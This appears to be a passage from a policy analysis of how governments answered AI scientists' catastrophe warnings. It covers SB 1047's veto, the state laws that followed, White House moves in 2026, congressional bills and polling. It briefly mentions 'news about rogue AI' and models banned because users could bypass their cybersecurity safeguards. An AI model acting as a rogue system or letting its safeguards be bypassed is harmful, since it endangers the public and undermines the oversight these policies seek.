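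The record contains only public statements. An official put off by the disagreement might give a different reason for refusing, and one who had already decided to refuse might use the disagreement as an excuse.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a good first test because several of the scientists supported it despite their differences. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or an attack causing at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

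Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a joint letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, although it wasn't the remedy any of them most wanted. Russell, for example, wants developers to prove that a system is safe, which is a far stricter standard than the bill's "reasonable care". Anthropic had asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk also supported the bill. Both houses passed it by roughly three to one.

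Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing. He still wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not cite disagreement over remedies among the scientists who warned of catastrophe, and the three best known of them had all supported the bill.

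Opponents did use other scientists against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers, and Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she announced her opposition to the bill. Li's case is the closest match to the first kind of evidence, because she favours governing AI and objected to this remedy. But she had not joined the warnings of extinction, so closer agreement among Hinton, Bengio and Russell could not have removed her objection.

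OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. The members disputed the diagnosis, because in their view the bill concentrated on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing.

### What California and New York passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the old one. In New York, Hinton and Bengio backed the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's law.

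| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | No |
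| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training, up to 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 gives some support to the idea that action follows agreement, since the experts who shaped it included a leading opponent of SB 1047. But Wiener had also dropped the requirements that companies disliked most, so we can't tell whether the wider agreement or the lighter burden got the bill signed. The burden is light. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which OpenAI was seeking money in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same month, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law with its Astra models (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*).

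In late 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to establish a moratorium on state AI policies, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Rep. Don Beyer's office. Five House Democrats responded with a bill to repeal the order. Despite the order, Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

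### How officials answered the calls of September 2026

The second test came when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, days after Hinton had warned of extinction on television. Russell and Häggström attacked Amodei's plan, but more leading figures than ever before publicly agreed that development was going too fast.

Officials in Washington mostly answered by talking about China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had responded to the earlier warnings from company researchers by saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Trump and Johnson both accepted that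 some guardrails might be needed, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but Trump gave no details.

They also gave economic reasons and questioned the danger. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees lightly regulated AI as a boost to the economy. Trump said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, and called their fears "a hoax". Huang, whose company sells the chips, also thinks people exaggerate the risks. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals.

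Governments elsewhere were no more supportive of slowing AI. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the slowdown an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

None of these people is reported to have cited the scientists' disagreement over remedies. Amodei, Russell and Häggström were contradicting each other in public that autumn, and a politician looking for an excuse could easily have quoted them. Sacks came closest to one side of their argument when he told the companies to slow down if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Häggström gives companies much the same advice, but because he believes the danger is real. Sacks was exploiting the difference between what the companies said and did, which would have been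 just as embarrassing if every scientist had agreed with Amodei.

Opponents' silence about the scientists' division is only moderate evidence that it hasn't weakened them. Suppose that six prominent opponents (Newsom, Trump, Johnson, Bessent, Sacks and Huang) would each have a 20 percent chance of mentioning the division if it weakened the scientists, and no chance if it didn't. If it did weaken them, the chance of all six staying silent would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Somebody who initially thought it 50 percent likely that the division mattered should then lower that to about 21 percent. The actual reduction should be smaller, because several of the six are political allies who repeat each other's arguments.

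Disagreement might have hurt the scientists by letting politicians respond to whichever remedy was easiest to refuse. Johnson argued against a moratorium, though Amodei's essay of the day before had asked for a slower pace, not a halt. A united group could have replied that nobody was asking for a moratorium, but some of these scientists were. Politicians often exaggerate such requests, though, so Johnson might have done so even if the scientists had agreed.

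Critics outside government mostly disputed the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than the proposed remedies. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that journalists have been too ready to assume its builders know best. His essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. If she and Ball are right, a joint plan from the same experts would only make the problem worse.

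### What the White House did anyway

Fifteen days after using the word "hoax", Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

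In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

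Outside auditing is one of the few measures that nearly everyone in the dispute accepts. Lifland and Amodei both want it, and the Cambridge paper supports it too. The White House therefore moved furthest where the scientists agreed most, as we would expect if agreement helps. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, so the measure was also the easiest for companies to accept.

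The administration took its most forceful step without waiting for scientists to agree. In June 2026 it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States had no AI safety law. Officials who reject talk of extinction were willing to stop a product when they saw a specific threat to national security.

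### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made many proposals on AI, but none has become law. In June 2026 a bipartisan group published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). In July some of them introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

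Senators were backing different remedies too. John Kennedy wanted a "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Nix found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do (2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*). But lawmakers disagree about most things, and there is no sign that Kennedy and Sanders chose different remedies because they had listened to different scientists.

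By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change since June.

| Bill | Main remedy | Who would test models | Who has asked for something similar |
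|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (Trahan, Democrat) | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Anthropic, in its June framework |
| MONITOR (Schiff, Democrat) | A licence before release | Independent organisations | Russell |
| SAFE AI (Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican) | Government safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability | Government evaluators inside companies | Amodei and Lifland on pace, Bengio and Aguirre on liability |

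The last column compares the bills with people's proposals, not their endorsements. Hashim and colleagues name no scientist who has endorsed any of the three, so these bills are a weaker test than SB 1047, where we know who supported the text. Russell would also want stronger evidence of safety than either independent testers or the government can now supply.

The SAFE AI draft combines the most remedies. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, limit either how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the "inputs" used to develop them. The first option resembles Amodei's speed limit, and the second could cover Lifland's cap on research compute. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Legislators can therefore pass one bill without settling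 the argument between Amodei and Lifland, but the centre's officials would then have to pick a limit, and the two men would recommend different numbers.

Most of the draft bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028. Christiano thinks a dangerous superintelligence could exist well before then, so on his view the emergency powers matter far more than the rest of the bill.

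### Canada's stability board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board". BetaKit reported that the board would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models, and would include ways to report incidents. This would cover much of what Russell and Amodei want, as well as the incident body in the scientists' October 2026 letter. Solomon suggested the board about two weeks before the letter came out, so the letter didn't prompt him.

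The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board recommends standards but can't legally force countries to adopt them. If Solomon's version worked the same way, countries could join without accepting inspections or a halt, but they could also ignore it when their own companies were ahead.

Canada's support for Bengio is clearer evidence that a scientist can influence a government without getting his colleagues to back his remedy. Canada and Germany promised to fund his nonprofit's work on a kind of AI that Hinton, Russell and Tegmark have not asked for. But research funding is much easier to win than a law that restricts companies.

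### What the public wants

Polls give little reason to think the public is waiting for the scientists to agree. In a survey the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, 64 percent of American adults wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development and three-quarters wanted strong regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*. At least 39 percent must have wanted both, since the two figures add up to about 139 percent, so many people evidently don't see a pause and regulation as competing remedies. Gallup asked a more careful question in 2025 and found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred faster development.

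Poll answers about particular remedies depend heavily on how the pollster describes the remedy. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, found that between 59 and 70 percent of Californians favoured SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, after telling people that it could mean huge fines for small start-ups and drive jobs out of the state. We can't learn from polls like these whether voters prefer licences to a waiting period, and probably few people have thought about the difference.

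In 2025 researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences. The disagreement over remedies probably didn't cause this, since few Americans would have heard of it by then, but the scientists' own warnings may have lowered trust in their profession. Views of AI scientists were, however, less divided by party than views of climate scientists, which should help anyone trying to build a coalition.

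### Did governments act after the scientists agreed?

Governments responded quickly to the one-sentence warning of May 2023. About a week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first international summit on AI safety. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

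This is the best evidence that agreement brings influence, though before the statement appeared, ChatGPT had already made AI an urgent subject and Biden's staff had met company heads. But the scientists agreed only about the danger. They had split in public over the pause letter two months earlier. The split did not stop governments from acting, but it may have made it easier for them to choose mild measures.

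Other moments of agreement achieved much less. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and a very broad group of public figures endorsed a ban on superintelligence. No major government adopted one, and Trump's order against state AI laws came less than two months later. The attention in September 2026 owed much to events. Coxon, whose resignation set off the public alarm, was a junior researcher making claims that far more eminent people had made for years. Kahn attributes Coxon's impact to news about rogue AI, people's own experience with AI agents, and the approaching stock-market listings.

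The change of president affected AI policy more than any open letter did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. The scientists were no more divided then than when Biden signed it.

### Competition, lobbying and disbelief

Competition with China is the reason American officials give most often, and people who worry about AI give it too. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports a discussion among three Stanford academics who shared many concerns but recommended different measures, and it cites the race between the two countries as one reason a pause is hard to imagine. Even if every scientist backed a single plan, they would still have to answer Bessent. Their disagreement makes the answer less clear, because Lifland would pause before a deal with China and Amodei would pause only as part of one. But competition with China can't be the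 whole explanation, since Newsom didn't rely on it when he vetoed SB 1047, and it counts much more against halting AI than against audits.

Industry lobbying explains the state laws better than the scientists' disagreement does. Companies fought SB 1047, and the laws that followed lacked its costliest requirements. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the state assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, even though the company now says it welcomes outside evaluators.

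Disbelief in the danger best explains Trump's first reaction, since someone who thinks the threat is a hoax has no reason to compare remedies. It explains less about Johnson, who accepts the need for safeguards, and nothing about Newsom, who wrote that he took the danger seriously. These explanations can also reinforce one another. A company that wants to avoid audits can pay lobbyists to warn about China, and a politician who doubts the danger from AI will find that warning easier to believe.
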